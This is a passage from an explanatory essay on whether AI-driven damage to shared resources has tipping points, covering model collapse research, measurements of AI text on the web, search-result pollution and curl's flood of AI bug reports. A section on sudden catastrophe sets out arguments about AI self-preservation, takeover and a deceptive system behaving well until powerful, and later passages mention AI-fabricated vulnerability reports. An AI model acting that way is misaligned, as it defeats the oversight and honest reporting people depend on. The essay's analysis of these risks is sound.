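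To test for tipping, Börner and Dijkstra first assume that nothing unusual is happening. They fit a linear model, in which doubling the pressure doubles the response after allowing for delays, and check whether it can account for what occurred. In one set of climate simulations, such a model roughly reproduced the Atlantic circulation under moderate emissions. Under high emissions, the circulation weakened by over five million cubic metres of water per second more than the model predicted. They traced the difference to a known feedback loop involving salt, so they counted the extra weakening as tipping.

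Researchers could in principle apply the same procedure to an AI commons, though it would have three limitations. The result depends on choosing a suitable linear model, and in another set of Börner and Dijkstra's simulations a poor choice misclassified some cases. The new pattern must also last at least as long as the transition did, so the test can confirm a tipping event only well after it has begun. Finally, passing the test does not show that a change is irreversible, since the lake with b = 0.7 could pass even though its changes are reversible. Börner and Dijkstra also leave open how their definition applies to systems that adapt, which would include societies.

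The outcome can also depend on how long the system stays beyond the threshold, as Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox (2025) point out in *Climate tipping is not instantaneous*. In the lake equation with b = 0.6, suppose the lake is resting in its clear state at an inflow of 0.1 and the inflow rises to 0.11, above the threshold of about 0.102. Phosphorus then takes about 19 units of time to climb from 1/3 to 1/2. If the farmers return the inflow to 0.1 before then, the lake clears again. If they wait longer, it still turns murky. At an inflow of 0.12, they have only about 9 units of time. The further the pressure exceeds a threshold of this kind, the less time there is to reverse it.

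### A single decisive event

Some researchers think slow damage is the wrong thing to worry about, whether or not it has thresholds. In a passage Kasirzadeh quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in 2002 that people might give the first superintelligent machine "goals that lead it to annihilate humankind". Two ideas support the warning. According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable system could pursue almost any aim. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, such a system would try to preserve itself and remove obstacles whatever its aim.

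Bostrom's best-known illustration is a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible. It has reason to get rid of people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain atoms it could use. The catastrophe comes when the machine is able to overpower everyone, and it doesn't depend on damage accumulating in a shared environment.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose early informal writing shaped this debate, and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that developers cannot determine what goals the AI systems they train end up with. They also argue that the first failure of a superintelligent system would leave no survivors to learn from it.

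If they are right, slow damage to the web or to public knowledge is a lower priority for two reasons. First, people could rebuild a ruined web or do without it, whereas extinction would also remove every later generation that might have recovered. Second, a society can watch one online community decline and learn to protect the next, but it cannot learn to prevent takeovers by going through one first. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than a series of events that are bad in total. This definition excludes Kasirzadeh's scenario only by how it is worded, so it does not show that a slow collapse could never be as bad.

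This view is compatible with everything the cascade view claims about mechanisms. The disagreement is over priorities. Even a web that behaved exactly like the lake with b = 0.4 would be a smaller problem than a takeover, if a takeover were likely enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor call that risk speculative, meaning that it may turn out to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. They expect everyday use to expose a machine that takes orders too literally. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. One objection is that a deceptive system would behave well until it had enough power. They regard deception as an engineering problem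 and say that AI can help detect it, although they note that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models.

Damage to public knowledge could also make a takeover harder to prevent, because stopping a dangerous AI project requires officials and voters who can find out what the project is doing and believe what they find. Kasirzadeh treats sudden and gradual catastrophe as complementary routes to the same end.

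Remedies can conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor favour spreading powerful AI widely, partly through models that anyone can download, so that defenders have it and no single failure affects everyone. Someone who fears a takeover may want to limit powerful AI to a few closely watched developers.

### Where the views part

Five disagreements separate the cascade view from its rivals, and evidence could bear on each of them.

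1. Does the damage feed itself? The way to find out is to hold the outside cause steady and watch what happens. If AI companies stopped increasing the amount of text they put on the web and its quality still kept falling after the usual delays, that would favour the cascade view. If the damage levelled off, it would favour Kopp's gradual picture. For damage that spreads from case to case, such as an error that one AI agent passes to others, the reproduction number is the thing to measure.

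2. Are there thresholds? Two similar communities that face the same pressure from AI and remain in very different conditions would be evidence for them, provided nothing else explained the difference. Damage that rises and falls in proportion to pressure, over a wide range, would be evidence against. A sudden decline proves little by itself, because its cause may also have been sudden.

3. Can people repair the damage? Here the useful cases are those in which someone has removed the pressure. A commons that recovers soon after the pressure returns to its earlier level supports Narayanan and Kapoor. One that needs a much deeper cut, or never recovers unaided, supports the cascade view. A technical fix that works in the laboratory but that nobody has the authority or money to apply would not count as repair.

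4. Will a warning come in time? On the adaptation view, problems show up in minor uses of AI before they reach major ones. The cascade view expects a commons to look healthy until it is close to the edge, and a deceptive AI system might give no warning at all. The best evidence would be a record of past declines that showed whether any indicator moved first, how far ahead, and how often it moved when nothing followed. A warning must also be precise enough for people to act on. In an earlier experiment by Hurlstone and colleagues, news that cut uncertainty about the threshold by 70 per cent had no effect, while a cut of 90 per cent more than doubled the groups' chances of success. In the newer one, some groups learned halfway through that they would need about 150 tokens instead of 100. They paid in much more from then on, but they could add at most 100 tokens in the remaining rounds, and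 the warning may have come too late to save them.

5. Is early action worth its cost? Narayanan and Kapoor have history on their side when they warn about restrictions. The US government once limited exports of encryption software for fear that criminals would use it, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. Their objection is much weaker against cheap measures that governments can easily withdraw, such as monitoring a commons or keeping clean copies of it. Evidence that repair takes longer than the damage does would strengthen the case for acting early, and evidence that people usually fix such problems at moderate cost would weaken it. For those who expect a takeover, the question is whether this work draws money and attention away from preventing one. The budgets and staffing of safety organisations could help answer that.

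## Whether training on AI-written text has a point of no return

Developers train language models largely on text from the web, some of which earlier models wrote. When each generation is trained partly on the output of the last, models can lose accuracy or variety, which is called model collapse. The commons here is the web as a source of training text, and its stock is the usable human writing on it. Whether this recycling has a point of no return, as the lake's does, depends mainly on what happens to the old human text and how much new human text keeps arriving.

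### How copying loses information

The simplest version of the problem replaces the language model with a bell curve, or normal distribution. Suppose people's heights follow a normal distribution with variance σ². The first model is a bell curve with the same average and variance as a sample of n heights. It generates n new heights at random, and the next model learns only from those.

The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance, which is the value that makes the observed sample most probable, tends to come out slightly low. It measures spread around the sample's own average, which always fits the sample at least as well as the true average does. The expected estimate is (1 − 1/n) times the true variance, and the shortfall compounds, so after t generations the expected variance is

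σ²(1 − 1/n)ᵗ

With n = 100, each generation loses an average of 1 per cent of its variance, so about 37 per cent remains on average after 100 generations. A few chains that keep much more by chance raise that average, and a typical chain keeps only about 13 per cent.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance eventually shrinks to zero even when the estimate is corrected for bias. Random errors in the variance compound from one generation to the next, so a fall of 10 per cent followed by a rise of 10 per cent leaves it 1 per cent lower. The average also wanders, because each generation misses the previous one's average by a small random amount and nothing corrects these errors.

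Rare cases disappear first. Suppose one document in 20,000 mentions a certain disease, and each model in the chain learns from 10,000 documents. There is a 61 per cent chance that the first sample doesn't mention the disease, in which case the model trained on it never writes about the disease and no later model can learn of it. A disease mentioned in one document in 1,000 has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of disappearing in the first round, though it may become rarer by chance and disappear later. If the copying goes on long enough, only one kind of document is left.

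Total collapse, the final stage, is extremely remote. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, calculate that the expected number of generations before it occurs grows in proportion to the sample size multiplied by the variety of the original data. They put the public stock of text at around a quadrillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Taken at face value, this means developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. The more realistic danger is the loss of rare knowledge, which can begin in the first generation.

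Copying of this kind has no threshold, because the bell curve loses the same fraction of its variance, on average, in every generation. The loss is irreversible within the chain, since a model cannot recover information that is missing from its predecessor's output, but anyone who kept the original height data can start again.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues also tested the idea on OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation of every passage, and trained the next model on the continuations. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. Training on the real articles cut perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations were trained on none of the original articles, performance declined, and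 the models began to produce passages that the original model would never have written. When each generation's training data also included a random 10 per cent of the original data, the decline was minor.

The paper describes the damage as "irreversible defects". *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) still reports that researchers generally consider collapse irreversible and recovery nearly impossible. This is reasonable for a model that has already lost the information, but a developer can discard that model and train another on better data. The severe results also come from experiments that discard all the human text after the first round, whereas the web still contains human text.

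Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens if AI output piles up alongside the original data instead of replacing it. The answer is easiest to see in their analysis of linear regression, which fits a straight line to noisy points. If each generation's data replace the last, the expected squared error after k generations is k times the error of the first. If the data accumulate, the multiplier is

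1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 generations the error is therefore 100 times the original under replacement and 1.63 times under accumulation. The difference arises because the kth batch makes up only 1/k of the pool. Its noise moves the fitted line 1/k as far, which adds only 1/k² as much squared error.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Replacing the stories with each model's output made every model worse over successive generations, while adding the output to the stories left performance the same or slightly better. The extra data alone did not explain the difference, because models trained on a purely synthetic collection that grew at the same pace still got worse, though more slowly.

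GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories in that experiment, so it shows the value of keeping the starting material, whoever wrote it. Accumulation also worked less well for images. A model trained on photographs of faces still got worse, though much more slowly than under replacement. It still varied the main features of faces, such as gender, but no longer seemed to generate some rarer details, such as glasses, even though the original photographs remained in the training data.

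### Different meanings of collapse

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict this reassurance. It reports that as little as 1 per cent synthetic data in a training set can cause collapse, meaning that larger and larger training sets stop improving the model. Suppose that 1 per cent of height measurements come from a ruler that reads 10 centimetres too high. The average settles 1 millimetre too high, and further measurements don't help if the same share of them comes from the bad ruler. The paper also reports that larger models can make the problem worse, although models far larger than needed to fit their training data may reduce it.

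A lower limit on error is harmful, but it is not a self-reinforcing loop, because training on flawed data does not make that data worse. Dohmatob and colleagues' calculation covers a single round of training on a fixed mixture, so it cannot show whether damage grows from one generation to the next.

Schaeffer and colleagues examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. Under one definition, any increase in error is collapse. Another requires error to grow without limit, and a third requires only that rare data disappear. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled within five generations and then levelled off. The experimenters called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that keeping earlier data when adding AI-generated data avoids collapse.

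Definitions can also shift within a paper. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that in Shumailov and colleagues' Gaussian theorem, the model moves ever further from the truth because its average wanders, not because its variance shrinks. In the same paper's language experiment, perplexity rose at first and then fell back to a plateau 12.5 to 50 per cent above that of the first model. That increase may be bad for a developer, but it levelled off rather than continuing to grow.

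They forecast that overall error will not grow without limit, because human text remains available and developers are getting better at selecting data. They do expect some rare data to be lost, but cannot say how much or how soon. The harm could fall mainly on minority groups, whose language and circumstances appear less often in the data. A test that measures only average performance could miss this harm.

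Accumulating data does not protect every kind of model. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) proves that repeated maximum-likelihood estimation stays accurate under two main conditions, even as the original data become a vanishing share of the pool. Small changes in the model's parameters must produce only small changes in its output, and each round must add enough samples. The number of samples required grows very slowly with the number of rounds.

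Barzilai and Shamir also constructed models that break the smoothness condition and collapse quickly, even when all the original data is kept. In one, the first model is almost perfect but has a tiny chance of producing a value far outside the real range. If such a value appears in the synthetic data, the best-fitting second model puts a tall, narrow spike on it and ends up far from the truth. This is the closest the theory comes to a small shock causing a sudden flip. But they regard the construction as artificial and believe that neural networks mostly satisfy the theory's conditions, at least approximately.

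### How much new human text is enough

Gerstgrasser and colleagues added no new human data after the start, but people continue to write on the web. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) studied a more realistic case of repeated Gaussian fitting, in which every round adds a batch of real and synthetic samples to the pool. The model treats all samples alike because nobody can tell which are real.

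They found that the model converges on the truth if and only if a particular sum grows without limit. Each round adds one term to the sum, which is the real share of the new batch multiplied by the batch's share of the whole pool. Any fixed share of real data meets this condition, even 1 per cent. With batches of equal size, the real share can even fall towards zero if it falls slowly enough. A share that shrinks like 1/ln t, where t is the number of rounds, is sufficient, but one that shrinks like 1/√t is not. With no new real data, the squared error in the average never falls, but it also never exceeds twice its first-round value.

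This appears to conflict with strong collapse, in which 1 per cent of bad data does lasting harm, but the bad data come from different sources. Dohmatob and colleagues' source stays wrong, like the faulty ruler. Turgeman and Tirer's synthetic data come from the current model, so they improve as real data improve the model. AI text on the web probably has some of both kinds of error. New data can correct a mistaken fact in the next model, but a tendency that every model shares may persist however much text developers collect.

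Convergence can also be too slow to be useful. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, the error falls at the same rate as with purely real data, apart from a constant factor, so halving the squared error takes about twice as much data. Halving it takes four times as much data if three-quarters of each batch is synthetic, 32 times as much at 90 per cent, and about 10¹⁵ times as much at 99 per cent.

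Past the halfway point, therefore, the model still converges on the truth, but more slowly. This is not a tipping point, because lowering the synthetic share restores the faster rate. At 99 per cent, though, the damage would be irreversible in practice for a developer who could not filter the data, since nobody can collect 10¹⁵ times as much text. In a simulation with a million samples, of which 90 to 95 per cent were synthetic, perfect detection increased the effective amount of data about a thousandfold.

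Experiments with an image generator broadly agreed with the theory. The generator improved on its starting point whenever each batch contained some real images, though more slowly when there were fewer. But with a high share of synthetic images, it eventually stopped improving, which the Gaussian model does not predict. Turgeman and Tirer suggest that a simple training method may be the cause. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), published two months earlier, gives a less hopeful view, citing evidence that small, fixed proportions of real data are not enough. Both views could be right in practice, because a model that converges only after an astronomical number of rounds will look like one that never recovers.

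### Contamination as an epidemic

Most of this research follows a single line of models. Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, instead considers many models that share many collections of data, and borrows the mathematics of infectious disease. A collection counts as contaminated if it contains enough AI text to make models measurably worse, and a model counts as contaminated if it has trained on too much of that text. Contaminated models pass the problem to collections by publishing text, and contaminated collections pass it back through training. The reproduction number is

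R0 = √(βD βM / [(γD + μD)(γM + μM)])

Here βD is the monthly rate at which models contaminate data, and βM is the rate at which data contaminate models. People remove contamination from data at the rate γD and retrain contaminated models on clean data at the rate γM. Data collections go out of date at the rate μD, and models retire at the rate μM. The fraction under the root is the number of new contaminated collections that one contaminated collection produces through the models trained on it. The square root gives the average for each of the two steps, from data to models and from models to data.

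Wang's baseline values are βD = 0.216, βM = 0.340, γD = 0.099, μD = 0.02, γM = 0.060 and μM = 0.03. The numerator is then 0.216 × 0.340, or 0.0734, and the denominator is 0.119 × 0.09, or 0.0107. The ratio is 6.86 and its square root is 2.62, which is above 1, so contamination spreads.

If only the removal rate for contaminated data changes, γD + μD has to reach 0.0734/0.09, or 0.816, to bring R0 down to 1. That means removing about 0.80 a month, eight times the baseline. Retraining alone would have to rise almost tenfold, to about 0.59 a month. Because the two terms multiply, smaller increases are enough if both rates rise. Removal at 0.29 a month and retraining at 0.21, each three to four times the baseline, would bring R0 down to 1.

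Unlike the lake, the version of the model that Wang recommends has no hysteresis. A removal rate high enough to prevent an outbreak will also end one, although recovery is slow when R0 is only just below 1. In this version, cleaned collections can become contaminated again. If this can happen immediately, the baseline rates lead to a steady state in which about 55 per cent of collections are contaminated. Raising the removal rate to 0.72 a month brings R0 to 1.05 and the contaminated share to about 2 per cent, and the share falls smoothly to zero as R0 falls to 1. Wang checked 200 random combinations of rates and found exactly one contaminated steady state whenever R0 was above 1, and none otherwise.

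Nobody has measured these rates for the real web. Wang calls them illustrative, and derives βD from six estimates of how common AI text was between 2023 and 2025. The removal rate is roughly the accuracy of AI-text detectors multiplied by a guess at how many platforms use them. R0 is 1.10 under more optimistic assumptions and 6.63 under more pessimistic ones. Wang also reports that R0 exceeds 1 in 98 per cent of sampled combinations, but this figure depends on the ranges Wang chose and is not the probability that contamination is spreading.

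Wang's equations also assume that only contaminated models contaminate data, but a model trained entirely on human writing can fill the web with AI text too. If AI text is becoming more common because more people use AI to write, its growth has an outside cause and is only weak evidence about a reproduction number. An outside source would also remove the sharp threshold, because some contamination would remain even with R0 below 1, and it would rise and fall with the amount of AI text people published.

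Wang's experiments with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, bear more directly on whether the damage reinforces itself. In each round, Wang trained a fresh copy on a mixture of new Wikipedia text and the previous model's output. Perplexity stayed at about 33.5 when all the text came from Wikipedia. The table shows how much higher it was with different mixtures.

| AI-written share of training text | Extra perplexity after one round | Extra perplexity after seven rounds |
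|---|---:|---:|
| 25% | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 50% | 1.87 | 2.44 |
| 75% | 3.68 | 5.08 |
| 100% | 15.49 | 93.45 |

When the mixture contained any real text, most of the damage came in the first round, and six more rounds added little. Only the chain without real text kept deteriorating rapidly, and its writing also became more repetitive, with the proportion of distinct two-word sequences falling from 0.68 to 0.38. A similar experiment on Shakespeare showed the same pattern, with perplexity rising from about 34 to 38 at a half-and-half mixture and to 221 with no real text. Wang does not claim a sharp threshold. In the mixed Wikipedia chains, statistical tests favoured slow growth in damage over a complete plateau, so greater damage remains possible after more than seven rounds.

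Having several different models might slow the decline. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided the same data among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models and retrained them on their combined output for ten rounds. The single model did best at first but deteriorated quickly, and the group of four had the best average performance over the ten rounds. The collapse was worse with larger models when there was little diversity. The benefit of diversity persisted when 10 per cent of the training data was real.

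Wang found a much smaller benefit from model diversity. With no human text, using five models instead of one reduced the extra perplexity from 87.6 to 85.6, and it made no detectable difference when half the text was human. Diversity may therefore matter mainly when human text is scarce.

AI output can also make models more alike without retraining. In *LLM Web Dynamics*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) had three models from American, Chinese and French companies repeatedly answer a question about the future of Bitcoin. Each model read a random half of a shared pool of posts before answering, then added its answer to the pool. The pool began with 20 human posts, and after 60 rounds the three models gave nearly identical answers. Keeping AI text out of training data would not stop this loop, because the models read that text when they look things up. But the experiment added no new human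 posts, so it has the same limitation as the chains trained without fresh text.

### What developers can repair

An archive of human writing is the most obvious safeguard. Schaeffer and colleagues note that leading AI companies already hold large collections from earlier years. AI text published today cannot destroy those copies, but a newcomer without an archive depends more on the current web. Everyone depends on it for recent events, new words and discoveries, which an old archive cannot contain.

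Developers have to filter newer text, and they may not know what to remove. Turgeman and Tirer describe reliable detection of AI text as an open problem. *SynthSentry*, a 2026 paper on detecting contamination, adds that earlier research on collapse offers no procedure for deciding whether an unlabelled collection is contaminated. It also cites evidence that a model can be fluent without being factually accurate. A filter based only on how well a text reads could therefore let through the most harmful text.

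If developers can identify the AI text, they can give it less weight in training instead of discarding all of it, an approach developed in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025). That paper also notes that accumulation, even when it prevents collapse, can leave a model worse than one trained purely on real data. Avoiding collapse in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' sense, which requires only that errors stay bounded, is therefore a low standard for developers, who want the best model available.

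Developers also use synthetic text on purpose. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that one round of training on natural text mixed with AI-rephrased text did not reduce performance at foreseeable scales. Mixing in AI-written textbook-style text often did, even when most of the mixture was natural, perhaps because a rephrased document still takes its content from a human source. The 2026 textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the standard advice to keep real human data in the mixture, and warns that relying on only a few synthetic sources makes a model more fragile. Barzilai and Shamir also cite studies in which even small amounts of ground-truth feedback substantially reduced the risk of collapse.

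Retraining on a cleaner collection completes the repair. This is expensive for a large model, but developers regularly train new models anyway and can use the collection for the next one. The delay is then closer to the interval between models than to the thousand years an over-enriched lake might need to recover. Products built on the damaged model would remain affected until their makers switched to the new one.

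Models have kept improving through 2026 despite training partly on web text that includes AI writing. Turgeman and Tirer treat this improvement as something a theory of collapse has to explain, and it is strong evidence against a general collapse so far. But AI text could still be causing losses that are outweighed by more computing power, better data selection and new training methods. A model can also become much better at mathematics while knowing less about an obscure dialect. The evidence still lacks a comparison of two otherwise identical large models, one trained on all recent web text and the other on the same text with the AI writing removed.

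### Applying the four questions

The shared stock at risk is only part of all human text: new human writing that developers can find and recognise as human. Private archives protect much of the older writing, but they are not a commons. A publisher of AI text makes new human writing harder to find but bears almost none of the resulting harm.

Damage from training on AI-written text can cause further damage. The mechanism is clear, and the effect is strong when models learn only from other models. When each round of training includes a substantial amount of real text, the experiments mostly show a one-time loss that then grows slowly or not at all. Wang's reproduction number would settle whether the damage sustains itself if researchers could measure the rates it depends on. To do that, they would first have to separate AI text that exists because models trained on AI text from AI text that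 exists because people asked for it.

Nobody has found that training on AI-written text has two stable states under the same conditions, as the lake does when b = 0.6. The epidemic model has a threshold without hysteresis, and the Gaussian model has a point beyond which learning slows. The sudden failures that Barzilai and Shamir constructed require models unlike those developers normally use.

If a language model can learn only from its own output, it cannot regain what it loses, but developers can replace it as long as the human text survives somewhere. Knowledge is strictly irrecoverable only if no surviving text or person preserves it. The loss could become irreversible in practice if AI text made up nearly all new writing and nobody could filter it out. However, all these mathematical models take the supply of new human text as given. If AI also led people to write less, the human share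 would fall for a reason the equations leave out, and better filters could not replace the missing text.

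## Whether AI text is degrading what people can find and check

People who look things up depend on human writing, as AI developers do. They need to find a page that answers their question, and they need someone to have checked that the answer is right. AI text could make both harder by filling search results with pages that repeat the same few sources, and by giving the volunteers who check software, encyclopaedia articles and research papers more work than they can do.

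### How much of the web AI has written

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Pew Research Center, 2026), Bestvater, Smith and colleagues used a program that detects AI writing to check 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web. The non-profit Common Crawl made the snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. In the July 2026 snapshot, the program found significant signs of AI writing or editing on 10 per cent of all pages and 35 per cent of those dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

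The 35 per cent figure covers only recent pages with a publication date in their code, because the researchers had no other way to date a page. Only 10 to 15 per cent of pages had such a date, and they are not a random subset. Blogging and news software usually adds a date automatically, while a shop's product page may have none. The figure is too high for recent pages as a whole if the sites that date their pages use AI more than other sites do, and too low if they use it less.

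The detector also makes mistakes. It flagged about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT, most of which people presumably wrote. The researchers ran some of the pages through a second detector from the same company, Pangram, and the two agreed on 96 per cent of them. But AI pages are a small minority, so two detectors that flagged pages at random, at the same rates, would agree about 90 per cent of the time. The results are more reliable for the trend than for any single page.

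On .com sites, the share of pages the detector flagged stayed at about 1.1 per cent from January 2021 to July 2022. The half-yearly averages from January 2023 to January 2026 are 1.6, 2.8, 3.8, 4.7, 5.5, 6.6 and 9.35 per cent. The share grew steadily by roughly one percentage point every six months until the last step, when it rose 2.7 points. The latest average covers 41,000 pages, so that jump is far too large to be sampling noise, but one step is not enough to tell whether growth has sped up for good. On .edu and .gov sites the share is only about 1 per cent, though that is roughly twice what the detector flagged there before ChatGPT.

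Even a lasting acceleration in the amount of AI text would be poor evidence of a threshold. The amount of AI text is a pressure on the web, like farm runoff in the lake example, and it can rise abruptly just because more people find AI useful. Evidence of a threshold would have to come from the condition of the web, such as how varied or accurate its pages are.

### What changed as AI text spread

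Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, looked for such changes. They drew monthly samples of web pages from the Internet Archive, covering August 2022 to May 2025. They took the oldest saved copy of each page and used another Pangram detector to classify its longest paragraph, if that paragraph had at least 100 words. By mid-2025, about 35 per cent of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted.

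This matches Pew's figure for dated pages, but the match is weak confirmation because both studies rely on the same company's detectors. They also differ in what they count. Dolezal and colleagues count websites that were new in a given month, while Pew counts dated pages from the whole period since ChatGPT's release.

Dolezal and colleagues then tested six common fears about AI text. For each, they chose a measure and checked whether it rose or fell with the AI share from month to month. A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The p-value is the probability of finding a correlation at least that strong by chance if there were none, and the researchers counted anything below 0.05 as significant. They also surveyed 853 American adults, and most agreed with each of the six statements.

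| Feared change | What the researchers measured | Correlation with AI share | p-value | Adults who agreed |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fewer distinct ideas | Average similarity in meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 | 61% |
| More false statements | Share of checked claims that evidence contradicted | −0.19 | 0.27 | a majority |
| Artificial cheerfulness | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 | 72% |
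| Fewer links to sources | Outbound links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 | 70% |
| Longer, emptier writing | How far the text can be compressed | −0.02 | 0.89 | 61% |
| One uniform style | Average overlap in three-character sequences | 0.24 | 0.17 | 83% |

The study supported only two of the fears. As AI text spread, pages became more alike in meaning and more positive in tone. The study found no significant fall in accuracy or in variety of style, although the public was most certain about style.

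Both positive findings could in principle have another cause, since anything else that changed steadily over those three years would also correlate with the AI share. A direct comparison of pages is more convincing. AI pages had an average positivity score of 0.70, against 0.34 for the rest. They were also about a third more similar to one another in meaning, but the scores were only 0.070 and 0.053 on a scale where identical pages would score 1, so the typical pair of AI pages still had little in common.

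The study's negative findings are also limited by small samples. With about 33 monthly samples, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.34 to be significant, so the study could easily miss a modest effect. The accuracy test is the least sensitive of the six. A language model extracted up to five factual claims from each page, and 50 recruits checked them against reliable sources. Each recruit covered five pages, for a total of at most 250 pages, or fewer than eight a month. A check of that size would probably have caught a surge in falsehoods, but not a slow increase.

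### Search results can lose variety without losing accuracy

People mostly read the pages a search engine ranks first, and so do AI systems that look things up before answering. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), who work for the search company NAVER, tested what happens when AI-generated pages compete for the top results.

The researchers took 1,000 questions with known answers and collected ten of Google's top results for each. A small OpenAI model, GPT-5-nano, then wrote 20 more pages per question by blending the originals and adding keywords that search engines reward, as a content farm would. The researchers added these pages one at a time, until AI had written two-thirds of the pool, and had two ranking programs choose the best ten. One was BM25, which matches words, and the other was a language model.

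AI pages were overrepresented in the top ten results. When they made up half the pool, they filled 68 per cent of the top ten places under BM25 and 76 per cent under the language model. At 67 per cent of the pool, they filled about 80 per cent under both. Yet the answers that another model wrote from these results were about as accurate as before, going from 68.2 to 67.7 per cent with BM25 and from 68.4 to 70.2 per cent with the language model.

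One reason is that about 67 per cent of the AI pages were factually correct, compared with 52 per cent of the pages they displaced. This may be because a blend of several pages has more chances to include the right answer. Readers did lose independent sources, but a test of average accuracy cannot detect that loss.

Suppose three people research a yes-or-no question separately and each publish a page with a 70 per cent chance of being right. If the first page a reader opens is wrong, there is a 91 per cent chance that at least one of the other two contradicts it, which gives the reader a reason to look further. Suppose instead that the second and third pages are AI rewrites of the first. Each page is still right 70 per cent of the time, so average accuracy is unchanged. But when the first page is wrong, the other two always repeat the error, so comparing all three gives the reader no more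 evidence than reading one. A correction to the original may also never reach the copies.

Yu and colleagues also tested deliberate deception by having the model write engaging pages and then replace names and numbers with plausible false ones. BM25 gave these pages 24 per cent of the top places when they made up half the pool and 19 per cent when they made up two-thirds. The language-model ranker kept out nearly all of them. Even with BM25, the answering model hardly ever cited the false pages, and accuracy fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. In this experiment, search was fairly good at rejecting falsehood but poor at preserving variety. Ranking every search with a language model would be too expensive for many large services.

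Yu and colleagues warn of a self-reinforcing decline in which AI systems write new pages from search results that earlier AI pages already dominate. Their experiment did not include that loop, because the model based the blended pages only on the ten original results and wrote the deceptive pages without using those results. The blended pages' advantage also did not keep growing as they spread. With BM25, they outnumbered the originals in the top ten by about 2.1 to 1 when the pool held equal numbers of each, and by 4.2 to 1 when it held twice as many blended pages as originals, so the advantage per page was the same. When the language model ranked the pages, the advantage per page shrank.

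### When reports arrive faster than people can check them

The time people have for checking is also a commons, and its stock is the amount of checking that the available people can do in a week. Anyone can send a bug report to a free software project or a paper to a public archive, and the sender does almost none of the work of assessing it. AI has made submissions much easier to write, but a person usually still has to decide what to do with each one.

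If a project has ten volunteers who can each assess five reports a week, they can keep up with 45 reports a week. At 55, the backlog grows by five a week, reaches 260 after a year, and keeps growing for as long as more than 50 arrive each week. The threshold at 50 is sharp, but there is no hysteresis. If arrivals fall back to 45 after that year, the volunteers clear five old reports a week and finish the backlog in another year.

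The result is different if overload drives people away. Suppose one volunteer quits each month that the team receives more than five new reports a week per person. After three months at 55 reports a week, seven volunteers are left. Arrivals then fall back to 45 a week. Ten people could handle that, but seven can assess only 35, so volunteers keep quitting until none are left. To stop the departures, the project has to cut arrivals to 35, recruit two people, or find a way to assess reports faster. As in the lake with b = 0.6, the same pressure can leave the system healthy or ruined, depending on what happened earlier.

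This all depends on overload making people leave. If overload instead attracts helpers or leads the project to change its rules, the feedback stabilises the team.

### Bug reports to curl

The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes about its workload almost weekly. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, Stenberg (2025) wrote that the project received three or four security reports a week in September 2025. Seven experienced maintainers assessed them, and each report took between a few hours and several days.

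Many reports at that time described problems that AI had made up. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines one about a crash that never happened in a function that did not exist. LWN, a news site about free software, lists several remedies that curl tried. It asked people to declare their use of AI on a form, but they stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. It banned users, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. At the start of February 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for security reports.

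The false reports then almost disappeared, though better AI models may have contributed as much to this as the end of the rewards. Accurate reports replaced them in even greater numbers. By April the volume was about double that of 2025, and about 15 to 16 per cent of reports identified real vulnerabilities, at least as high a rate as before AI (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). By May the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in *The pressure* (Willison, 2026).

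Filtering out AI text or falsehoods would not help with this kind of flood. Accurate reports take longer to assess than nonsense, and the maintainers feel obliged to read them. Stenberg (2026) argues in *ignore the slop* that ignoring a real flaw because AI found it would leave users exposed. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, thinks reports from strangers no longer deserve special treatment, because maintainers can run the same AI tools themselves. He thinks the bottleneck has moved from finding possible flaws to deciding which are real, and that attackers probably face the same bottleneck.

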